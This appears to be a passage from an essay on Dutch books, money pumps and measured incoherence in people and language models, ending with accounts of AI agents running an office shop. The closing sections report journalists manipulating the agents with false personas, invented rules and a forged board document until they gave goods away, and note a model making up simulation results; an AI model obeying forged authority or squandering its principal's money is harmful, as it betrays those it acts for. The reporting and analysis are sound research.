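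In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen finds nothing irrational in the man's decision. But he doesn't think the example counts against conditionalization as a standard for beliefs, since a being that could offer enough bliss could also bribe people to stop drawing valid inferences.

A benefit that compensates an agent for a loss may do nothing for the agent's principal. A purchasing manager who lets a supplier overcharge his employer in return for free dinners may gain overall, but his employer loses money. Anyone estimating the harm therefore has to decide whose gains and losses to count.

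### Large losses without exploitability

Suppose a woman has complete and transitive preferences and coherent probabilities, and wants to buy a used van. Vans like the one she wants sell for $6,000. She could still lose money in several ways:

- The seller has wound back the odometer, and she pays $9,000 for a van worth $6,000.
- The seller knows that the gearbox is failing and keeps quiet about it, so she pays $6,000 for a van worth $2,000.
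- She needs a van by Monday and can find only one for sale, so she pays $8,500 for it.
- She is wrongly convinced that the price of vans will double by spring, and buys four.
- She sends her brother, who thinks that she wants as much cargo space as possible. He comes back with a lorry that she has no licence to drive.

Making her more coherent would not prevent any of these losses. Bales argues that real people mostly exploit one another in such ways, and seldom through the formal structure of anyone's preferences. Fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from understanding the market better than others do, and employers and governments use their power. Someone determined to get an agent's money can use one of these methods if the agent won't trade in a cycle.

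Whether paying $8,500 for the van is a harmful loss depends on the woman's alternatives. If the seller would have accepted $7,000 from a tougher negotiator, she is $1,500 worse off than she could realistically have been. If he would have kept the van rather than lower the price, and she would rather pay than go without, she got a bad deal, but no better one was available. The usual price of vans matters only if someone would have sold her one at that price.

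### Gains missed by refusing to trade

An agent that never trades is safe from every Dutch book and money pump, but that rule can be expensive, and so can less drastic ones. Suppose a family protects itself from the standard money pump by never buying back anything it has sold. It sells its house to move abroad, and a week later the job abroad falls through. The buyer has changed his mind and offers the house back at the same price. The rule forces the family to refuse and buy a similar house for $30,000 more.

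Nobody has exploited the family, and the seller of the second house may have charged a fair price. A record of the family's trades would not show that it had missed a better trade. Rules against exploitation are therefore easy to overrate, because the losses they prevent are easier to see than the good trades they block.

### Pumps and books as symptoms

Many philosophers wouldn't be troubled to hear that exploiters are rare. David Lewis wrote, in a passage that Levy quotes, that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business with him. For Lewis, the problem is that the agent has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. An agent with a probability of 0.51 for rain and 0.51 for no rain values a certain dollar at $1 as cash, but at $1.02 as two bets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other paying $1 if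 it doesn't.

On this view, the fault lies in how people value bets, but Christensen thinks it lies in the beliefs themselves. Someone who wants nothing could still think that tonight's dinner is more likely to be sausages than to be either sausages or fish. Her opinions would be flawed even though she has no preferences that could be inconsistent.

Christensen argues instead that a degree of belief justifies treating certain odds as fair, other things being equal. The belief doesn't force anyone to bet at those odds, or even make them want to. If a person's beliefs justify a set of odds that would guarantee her a loss, something is wrong with the odds, and therefore with the beliefs that justify them.

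Maher objected that "other things being equal" leaves a gap in this argument. If the loss arises because other things are not equal, it may not be evidence against the beliefs. Christensen (2001) admits the difficulty in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*. For example, like the man who needs his bus fare, Christensen might accept either of two bets with roast ducks as prizes but not both, because a second duck would be worth much less to him than the first.

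Christensen replies by restricting the argument to a hypothetical "simple agent" who cares only about money and values her millionth dollar as much as her first. Winning one bet doesn't change what the next is worth to her, so a sure loss must come from her beliefs. He uses her as a test case because she makes it easy to see a fault that other people's beliefs may share. He thinks the same beliefs would be just as faulty in someone who cared about things other than money.

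Maher also argued that Christensen needs a version of the Package Principle, on which beliefs that justify each of two bets also justify the combination. Defending this principle by assuming that probabilities add up would be circular, since that is part of what the argument is meant to prove. Christensen answers that his own premises are about sets of bets and don't include this one, but he grants that a similar doubt might arise. If a simple agent gives a statement and its negation a probability of 1/3 each, she would sell, for about 67 cents, a pair of bets that together are sure to pay a dollar. Someone might still insist that her beliefs are fine.

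Christensen thinks that people can see such beliefs don't fit together even if they have never thought about the additivity rule. This seems right if the person who holds them considers 33 cents a fair selling price. But someone with very little evidence might pay 33 cents for either bet and yet refuse to sell either at that price. Her beliefs wouldn't then justify the losing trades, so Christensen's argument wouldn't show that they are flawed.

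Gustafsson took a similar approach to money pumps in a 2013 article. He removed the trader and had Mr. S. choose once from all three contracts. Mr. S. knows that whichever contract he chooses, he would prefer another. In Levy's summary, the threat of exploitation becomes a mere "dramatic device".

Levy thinks the old objections to the money pump still apply without the trader. Critics had said that money pumpers are too rare to give everyone a reason to avoid cyclic preferences. Levy argues that a single choice among all three options is rarely a problem either, since preferences between pairs often don't settle what someone prefers among all three. Critics had also said that Mr. S. could avoid the pump without changing his preferences. Levy argues that Mr. S. can avoid the problem with the single choice too, by choosing at random or by some method other than comparing pairs.

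Choosing at random would get Mr. S. a contract, but it wouldn't stop him from preferring another one. Levy's objection therefore depends mainly on his claim about pairs. That claim is convincing for Maurice, whose view of staying at home depends on where else he could go, but less so for the coffee drinker, since a cup with two lumps of sugar tastes the same whatever other cups are on offer.

Even if these arguments succeed, they don't show that anyone will lose money, because a money pump of Gustafsson's kind requires only that a trader could exist. The arguments may still give the owner of a program a reason to repair it. If the program assigns a probability of 0.51 to rain and 0.51 to no rain, those probabilities can't both be right, and the owner may rely on them for decisions other than bets, such as whether to water her crops.

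### Whether capable AI systems will stop being exploitable

Some writers on AI have used exploitability to predict how advanced systems will behave. Bales traces this argument to Steve Omohundro, who discussed it in 2007 and 2008, and to Yudkowsky. In Bales's reconstruction, any agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is exploitable, and sufficiently advanced AI systems won't be exploitable, so they will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

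Philosophers dispute whether a money pump exists for every axiom, particularly completeness and continuity. The prediction also requires that advanced systems avoid exploitation. The argument for this is that developers work to make their systems competent by keeping and improving the best ones and abandoning the others, and they may increasingly use AI to help. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this optimisation should make it less exploitable.

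Circular preferences can be corrected without anyone caring about the axioms. Arbital points out that a system's programmers may notice that they don't want it spending money on circular taxi rides. The system might also notice the waste and change itself, or its training might reward it for avoiding the loop.

Bales agrees that optimisation will probably make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will make them immune. A system gains nothing from immunity to exploiters it never meets, and those it does meet can use fraud or superior information instead. Immunity also has costs:

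- **Effort.** Developers could have used the same work to improve something else, such as the system's understanding of the stock market, which might save it more money.
- **Computation.** Calculating expected utilities exactly is intractable for a system that distinguishes very many possible states of the world. It can use a cruder description of the world or an approximate method, but then it loses detail or accuracy.
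- **Conflict with its successor.** Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and helps to train a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to replace C with A. Since the original system prefers C to A, it would see this as paying to make things worse. Bales notes that this cost arises only if the system cares about the outcomes themselves, whoever brings them about.

Bales also mentions evidence that greater intelligence may make agents more exploitable. Researchers have found that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them in various ways. An agent that notices finer differences between its options has more preferences to keep consistent. He doesn't treat this as decisive.

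*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sides with Bales, arguing that maximising expected utility isn't always a rational use of limited resources. Whether optimisation removes a particular pattern of behaviour also depends on what developers reward. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses systems that treat some constraints as absolute and wouldn't break them for any benefit. Training that rewards only the value of outcomes might wear such constraints away, because obeying them sometimes lowers expected value. If developers also reward the system for obeying the constraint, it has no such incentive to drop it.

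The best reply to Bales is to claim less than full immunity to exploitation. Arbital argues only that strong, general optimisation will remove losses that are easy to detect. If people can predict that an advanced system will waste money in some specific way, the system can probably predict it too. If the waste is large enough for people to care about, it should also be worth the system's effort to remove.

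This reply allows for some inconsistency. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a theorem is to be true, and later asks how likely it is that both the theorem and a lemma are true. The second answer should not be higher than the first, but it may well be if the lemma suggests a proof that the system hadn't thought of. Arbital accepts that no system with limited computing power can avoid all such lapses, and that an advanced system might keep a predictable inconsistency that does it no damage.

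Bales's own weaker conclusion is close to this. He thinks exploitability may push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and even more so where exploitation is a serious risk. A system could be hard for humans to exploit without being immune to every possible scheme. The remaining dispute is mostly about how strong the pressure will be and how many inconsistencies it will leave.

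Arbital's reply is convincing for the taxi loop, because the charges appear on a bill and the traveller ends up in the same place. It is less convincing when nobody records the loss, or when the loss falls on someone other than the person training the system. Arbital also describes a possible exception, in which developers make a system powerful by running fixed algorithms with enormous computing power and prevent it from modifying itself. It advises against any plan for safe AI that would fail if advanced systems did not become coherent.

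Even if the prediction were true, an owner could learn little from it about what her system will do. Bales notes that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns a positive value to each action the agent takes and zero to everything else. The brother who bought the lorry may therefore have been maximising expected utility. To predict anything, one has to add assumptions about the system's preferences.

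### Estimating the expected harm

A rough formula can help an owner decide what to repair. It is an original simplification for this purpose and does not come from the literature:

Expected harm = offers met × chance of acceptance × loss per round × rounds before the agent stops.

An offer here is one opportunity to draw the agent into a losing pattern, and a round is one pass through that pattern. The loss should be net of anything the principal gets in return. The net benefit of prevention is the expected harm minus the cost of preventing it. If this is negative, the principal does better not to pay for prevention.

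Compare an agent that falls for a money pump once with an agent that pays 5% too much for everything it buys:

| | Offers met | Chance of acceptance | Loss per round | Rounds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 money pump | 1 | 100% | $1 | 3 | $3 |
| Paying 5% too much on $40 purchases | 1,000 | 100% | $2 | 1 | $2,000 |

The agent that overpays may have coherent beliefs and preferences, but it loses more than 600 times as much as the agent that is money-pumped. If a programmer charges $200 to fix either problem, the owner ends up $197 worse off if she fixes the pump and $1,800 better off if she fixes the overpayments.

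Different numbers could reverse this. If the pump ran once a minute for eight hours while the owner slept, it would cost her $480. If she ran 1,000 copies of the agent and each lost $3, she would lose $3,000. The number of offers may also grow, because a trader who finds a profitable pump has reason to come back, and others may copy him.

The owner could limit the damage without changing the agent's preferences. A spending limit of $20 a day would stop the overnight pump after 20 rounds. But it would also block every $40 purchase, including the ones she wants the agent to make, so the cost of prevention includes the value of those purchases.

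## Measured inconsistency in people and language models

To estimate the harm from an exploitable agent, its owner needs to know roughly how much the agent loses in each round and how soon it stops. Economists have studied both in people, using laboratory trades and supermarket receipts.

### Trading against preference reversals

Suppose a man can have either a safe bet, with a 90% chance of $10, or a long shot, with a 10% chance of $90. He chooses the safe bet, but when asked to price each one, he values the safe bet at $8 and the long shot at $12. His prices rank the bets in the opposite order from his choice, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Many experiments have found this pattern.

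If the man will buy as well as sell at his own prices, a trader can sell him the long shot for $12, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from him for $8. The man has lost $4 and no longer holds either bet.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) traded against people in this way until their reversals stopped. Auctions can have a similar effect. After five rounds of a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, subjects' bids generally agreed with their choices. Five repetitions did not produce the same result when subjects set prices on their own.

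These findings suggest that a money pump may work on a person for only a few rounds if he can see what it costs him. If the man in the example notices the pattern after two rounds and stops trading, he loses $8. A program that keeps no record of its trades wouldn't detect the pattern.

### Pricing the inconsistencies of shoppers

People rarely quote prices for bets outside the laboratory, but their purchases can still conflict. If a household buys one basket of food when it could have bought another for less, economists infer that it prefers the first. The household should not buy the second basket when the first is cheaper. Suppose a woman shops as follows.

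| | January: coffee $2, cereal $1 | February: coffee $1, cereal $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 coffees and 1 cereal | $7 (she buys this) | $5 |
| 1 coffee and 3 cereals | $5 | $7 (she buys this) |

If these prices and her habits keep repeating, a trader could buy each basket in the month when it costs $5 and sell it to her for $7 in the other. He would make $4 on the two baskets. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, use this amount to measure how severe an inconsistency is. If a household buys basket x at prices p and basket y at prices q, then

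Money pump cost = p · (x − y) + q · (y − x),

where p · x is the cost of basket x at prices p. They divide the cost by what the household spent on the baskets to get the money pump index. The woman spent $14, so her index is 4/14, or 29%.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for cycles of two, three or four periods. They found at least one inconsistency in 396 households, but the average index was only about 6%. For a household with average food spending, $213 a month, that is about $12.80. Few households had a typical index above 10%.

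Some of these inconsistencies may not be real. The researchers used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of purchases, mostly because of coupons. They tested whether errors of this size could explain the inconsistencies and couldn't rule it out for any of them. They acknowledge that the test is lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it ruled out this explanation in only about 5% of cases.

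The researchers also simulated shoppers who divided their budgets at random. On average, only three or four out of 494 violated the rule, so counting inconsistent households would instead have made the random shoppers look far more consistent than the real ones.

The households also did not lose this 6%. Echenique and colleagues call their trader a fictional character, and take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent shoppers out of the market. A real trader would have to store groceries, predict prices and persuade people to buy from him instead of the supermarket. How much he could take also depends on the standard of consistency, and *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, each corresponding to a different standard of utility maximisation.

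### Treating a model's forecasts as prices

Researchers have measured the inconsistency of language models in much the same way, with an imaginary trader. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models in the experiment that produced the stock forecasts of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two narrow ranges and 0.8167 for the two together.

The researchers sampled 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date between August and December 2025. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for probabilities for the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session so that the model had no access to its other answers. This imitates a service that answers related questions from different users.

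Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, then gave the arbitrage profit, the most an exploiter can guarantee per dollar staked. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well as older and smaller ones.

The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. With total stakes of $100, an exploiter would have made 21 cents from the first and almost $20 from the second. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and at least 1 cent on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision allows a profit of at most 0.005 cents. The three forecasts above, which allow a profit of 1.1 cents, come from a case that Andrews and Sarkar describe as particularly incoherent.

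Nobody could have collected this money, because the models only answered questions and did not offer to bet. Andrews and Sarkar use the profit only as a measure of incoherence. An agent would lose the money only if it traded at its own forecasts and an exploiter found out several related prices and placed all the bets before the agent or its owner compared those prices.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the models' scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have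 improved their accuracy.

### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

Most of the further tests used GPT-OSS-120B. In one, Andrews and Sarkar showed it two stocks and added 16 questions about the pair, such as the probability that both would fall sharply on the same day. This raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test.

Extra questions also give the exploiter more bets to choose from, so the researchers compared sets with equal numbers of questions. In the linked sets, the joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-event probabilities. These sets still allowed higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

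The researchers also added a short note from the user to the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes they tried made the forecasts significantly less coherent. The largest effects came from a note in which the user felt optimistic about the stock and one in which the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. Irrelevant details could increase the arbitrage profit tenfold.

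A user's gut feeling might be weak evidence about an event, but it shouldn't make a model's answers contradict one another. Suppose a model, asked in separate sessions, would normally give a probability of 0.4 for a rise and 0.6 for no rise. If the user mentions 0.7 in both sessions and each answer moves halfway towards that figure, the answers become 0.55 and 0.65, which add up to 1.2 rather than 1.

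Other changes to the prompt had mixed effects:

| Change | Arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Fell |
| Suggest a forecasting procedure | Rose considerably |
| Name the company | Rose somewhat |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rose considerably |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Fell |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Rose |
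| Ask about all 14 events together | Fell almost to zero |

Even relevant information sometimes made the forecasts less coherent. Asking all the questions at once produced the most coherent forecasts, with only about as much incoherence as rounding would cause. But people who use a forecasting service don't normally ask for a whole set of related probabilities, and someone trying to exploit it would have good reason not to.

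### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also compared answers from separate conversations with answers from a single one. They asked about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Their 30 scenarios tested three rules. The rules were that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, that the probabilities of a complete set of outcomes should add up to 1, and that an event should be no more likely than a broader one that includes it.

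The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B. When they answered in separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma. These figures include Dutch books of any size, so some may have been tiny.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of opinions across conversations. Two conversations with one model are like the husband and wife who disagree about the weather and share a bank account. If both conversations can spend the same principal's money, an exploiter can buy a bet in one and sell it in the other.

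Software can act on a model's inconsistent answers even when no one is exploiting them. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) discusses Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for other programs to use. A company might send a customer's message to billing if the model gives a high enough probability that the message asks for a refund, and to general support if it gives a high enough probability that the message asks for something else.

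Kato reports an earlier audit in which the sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14. Such answers could let one message pass the test for both departments, or for neither. Jev's documentation at one point advised users not to expect separate answers to obey arithmetic rules.

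### Coherence without accuracy

The same documentation describes Jev as calibrated, meaning that events it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Kato shows that an incoherent model can also be calibrated. Suppose half of all messages are refund requests. When asked for the probability that a message is a refund request, a model always correctly answers 1 or 0. When asked for the probability that it isn't, the model always answers 0.5. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two answers for each message add up to 1.5 or 0.5 rather than 1. Conversely, coherent answers can be inaccurate.

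Dragonevskiy found that training a model to be coherent can go wrong, in a single-author preprint that had not been peer reviewed. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion, all far smaller than today's leading systems. He measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with words such as "yes" or "true", rather than asking it for a number.

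Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit within a single question format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians were all below that threshold, between zero and 0.024. He later found much larger inconsistencies between formats. When he asked the same question once in Russian with yes-or-no answers and once in English with true-or-false answers, an exploiter could make an average of 15 cents per dollar staked against the smallest model, 2 cents against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and 6 cents against the largest. Because he found this by looking back at the data, it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, though it agrees with what Filbry and colleagues found in separate conversations.

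The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's ages. For mountain heights and river lengths, however, the median profit from pairing a claim with its negation or a paraphrase was between 43 and 48 cents per dollar. This is close to the maximum of 50 cents, which the exploiter gets if the model is certain of both a claim and its negation, so the model was giving confident but contradictory answers about facts it hadn't learned.

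Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model in two groups of runs. In the first, the model learned only to answer factual questions. The second added a penalty equal to the profit an exploiter could make against the model with the best available bets. For pairs of a claim and its negation, the median profit was 0.331 in the first group and 0.003 in the second.

But two of the four penalised runs had become coherent by ceasing to track the truth. Dragonevskiy found that a model could do this by giving every claim a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but not with the facts. Either kind of answer passes if the exploiter checks only whether the prices are consistent with one another.

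In the next experiment, he added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. Over ten runs, the median profit on negations fell from 0.282 with ordinary training to 0.0015, and the average profit between formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85%, compared with 83% after ordinary training. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability.

The accuracy penalty alone reduced the profit on negations by a factor of about 2.4 but did not reduce the differences between formats, so those shrank only because of the exploiter. A second model family, Phi-3.5, showed similar gains. When he replaced the exact calculation of the best bets with a small network that had to find them, the network learned to put about 75% of its budget on bets that could guarantee a profit, up from about 50%, without being told which bets those were.

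The method worked less reliably on the largest model, where one run in four collapsed on factual questions. Low arbitrage profits can also be misleading, because a model that assigns 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation is coherent whether or not the claim is true. Even before training, the largest model was close to certain about nearly everything, including questions about made-up people and objects. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent gain in coherence with size was overconfidence. SmolLM3 had less of this problem, since it was more confident about real things than about fictional ones.

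An owner could therefore lose more money by making her agent harder to exploit. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.55 to rain and 0.50 to no rain, when the true chance of rain is 50%. The exploiter sells it a $1 bet on each outcome and makes 5 cents either way. If the owner retrains the agent to assign 1 and 0, there is no Dutch book, but the agent will pay $1 for a bet on rain that is worth 50 cents.

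### Do models have preferences that a trader could use?

The evidence on preferences is more limited. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) discusses a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, which showed that incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences in language models can be turned directly into Dutch books and money pumps, and proposed repairs.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), however, found generally transitive preferences in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, using choice experiments that psychologists had designed for people. All the violations occurred in the Chat and Instruct versions, which developers train further to hold conversations and follow instructions. The further training may introduce cyclic preferences, but these are old models and the result may not apply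 to current ones.

Andrews also reports widespread violations in tests of all four axioms of expected utility theory. Models that used additional reasoning tokens, meaning they wrote out more intermediate work before answering, did substantially better. If that holds for models that trade, those that answer immediately would be easier to pump.

A model may trade differently from how it answers questions about hypothetical choices. It might choose A over B in a questionnaire but refuse to give up B for A when it has a shopping budget and instructions from its owner. It might also rank the options differently if the trader described them in another order. A money pump would have to exploit the choices the model makes in each of those situations, which a questionnaire may not reveal. A better test would give the model a small budget, let it keep goods from one offer to the next, and count how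 often it paid to get back something it had already owned.

### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (Goldstein, 2024), Simon Goldstein argues that these failures follow from how language models work. A language model calculates how likely various words are to come next in a text, and its outputs reflect those probabilities. He claims that such a model is therefore guaranteed to give incoherent probabilities when asked for predictions and to have intransitive preferences when asked to choose.

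Predicting words could make a language model vulnerable to a Dutch book. Suppose a model completes "The chance of rain tomorrow is" with "60%" half of the time and "50%" the other half. An exploiter can repeat the prompt, sell the model a $1 bet on rain for 60 cents when the completion is "60%", buy it back for 50 cents when the completion is "50%", and keep 10 cents whether or not it rains.

Choices can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and A over C, each with a probability of 80%. These preferences are transitive, but if the model holds A and a trader offers C, it will swap one time in five. It will then probably trade C for B, and then B plus a cent for A. The chance of completing the cycle is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. If the model refuses an offer, the trader can repeat it until the model accepts, and so eventually collect the cent.

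The owner could prevent both losses by making the model always give its most likely answer, so randomness alone doesn't support Goldstein's conclusion. Randomness also wasn't the main cause of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar asked it each question five times, it gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions, and averaging the answers made them only slightly more coherent.

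Dragonevskiy offers a related argument that doesn't depend on randomness. Half of a model's training text might come from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, with the two groups tending to write in different styles. A perfect next-word predictor will use the style of a question as evidence about which group is writing. If the first group wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in the other, the model will price a bet on the claim at 60 cents when asked in the first style and 40 cents when asked in the second. An exploiter can make 20 cents by buying the bet at the lower price and selling it at the higher one. More data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

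This explains well why a model's answers might change with the wording, but it applies to a model that has learned only to imitate text. Developers can add other goals, as Dragonevskiy did when he penalised differences between formats. His models still predicted one word at a time, yet their answers became much more coherent, though not perfectly so. Goldstein could therefore still be right that they fall short of ideal rationality, but his claim that incoherence is guaranteed seems to need an assumption about what the model has learned. For example, the forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is coherent, and a next-word predictor could give the same answers.

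Agents that reason and use tools are a harder test of the argument. Filbry and colleagues tested how well models revise their probabilities as evidence comes in. An agent whose revisions depart predictably from conditionalization is open to Lewis's Dutch strategy. In one task, the model played Twenty Questions to identify an animal. In another, it had to classify fictional proteins from experimental results, with all the necessary probabilities given in the prompt.

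Without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study ended up giving the right answer a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian on the simpler protein task. In Twenty Questions, its probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

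A harder version of the protein task required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but when it had no way to run it, it made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal. The model wrote the program through next-word prediction, and the program did the arithmetic.

The same division of labour could protect a trading agent. It could store one probability distribution over outcomes in a file and have a program calculate every price from it. Those prices would be coherent even if the distribution was badly wrong. For choices, it could store a ranking without cycles and look up each offer in it. Goldstein's argument might still apply to the agent's decisions about what to put in the file, but a mistake there would produce a bad forecast rather than a Dutch book.

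This works only if the agent uses the file every time. An exploiter could open a new conversation in which the agent doesn't consult it, or describe a bet in terms so unfamiliar that the agent doesn't recognise it. Copies of the agent that each write their own file may again quote different prices. Filbry and colleagues recommend that systems keep an explicit record of their beliefs across conversations, partly so that people can inspect it, but they leave building one to future work.

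## What AI agents have lost for the people they act for

The tests of language models' forecasts used an imaginary exploiter and imaginary bets. Other researchers have let AI agents buy, sell and bargain, in some cases with real goods and money. Those agents lost money for the people they acted for when customers asked for discounts, told lies or bargained harder, and some agents overlooked a cheaper product. None of the losses came from a Dutch book or a cycle of swaps.

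### Discounts for anyone who asked

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The experiment, called Project Vend, was a partnership with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers in the office chat. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

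Employees talked Claudius into giving out many discount codes, and it let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. The cubes had started as one employee's joke, but when others wanted them too, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes, which Claudius then priced below what it had paid.

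The cube sales are the closest of these cases to a money pump. An agent that buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60 ends up where it started, but $20 poorer. In a money pump, though, the agent knows the terms and trades anyway because of how it ranks the options. Claudius hadn't done the research, so its loss doesn't show that its preferences were circular.

One employee questioned giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and eventually announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

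Claudius failed to carry out a plan, like someone who decides to keep her raffle ticket and then sells it. A customer couldn't have turned this failure into a money pump, because he couldn't sell his purchases back to the shop. Someone who bought a $4 drink for $3 couldn't return it for $4 once the discount ended. He could only wait for the next discount and buy again, which would cost the shop $1 if he would otherwise have paid full price.

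Claudius also missed chances to profit. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 a six-pack, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. This mistake would not appear in the accounts, but it may have cost the shop more than many of the discounts did.

Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and says that learning and memory were also serious problems. Many of the customers tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, so they probably pushed harder than ordinary shoppers would. But they were doing it for fun, and a professional with more to gain might have looked for a repeatable scheme.

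### A manager, better tools and a contract for onions

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item in stock and could collect payment before ordering. Its new instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also had a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently.

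The shop did better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused over 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many.

A refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, so a shop can give fewer discounts and still lose more money if refunds rise. Suppose a shop sells drinks for $4 and in one week gives 20 discounts of $1 and three full refunds. It loses $32. If it then gives only four discounts but nine refunds, it loses $40. Anthropic thinks the real shop may have begun to make money despite its manager. It credits the compulsory price checks more, and says its employees had also grown tired of asking for deals.

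One employee proposed a deal closer to the bets in the classical arguments, fixing a price in advance for onions he would buy in January. The manager suggested 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, the middle of the range of wholesale prices it had found. If the January price was higher, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it was lower, he would pay the shop. The shop would lose $60 at 80 cents a pound and gain $60 at 50 cents.

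Either side could have won this bet, so it wasn't a Dutch book. It would have become one if the employee had also persuaded the shop to promise to buy 400 pounds from him in January at 70 cents. He would then have made $20 whatever the price of onions. The agents were ready to go ahead with the single contract until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals in onions.

Employees also tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below market value. Gold is easy to resell, so a successful buyer could have made an almost riskless profit. This would have been arbitrage between the shop and the gold market, not a Dutch book. Anthropic mentions the attempts but no completed sales.

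### False claims and forged documents

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the agent for three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a single purchase.

The reporter Joanna Stern ran the machine, and To Vima republished her account. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One sent more than 140 messages to persuade the first version of the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a giveaway. Another invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused the agent of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then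 it was more than $1,000 in the red, although her newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager, held out for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. The manager accepted this, and everything was free again.

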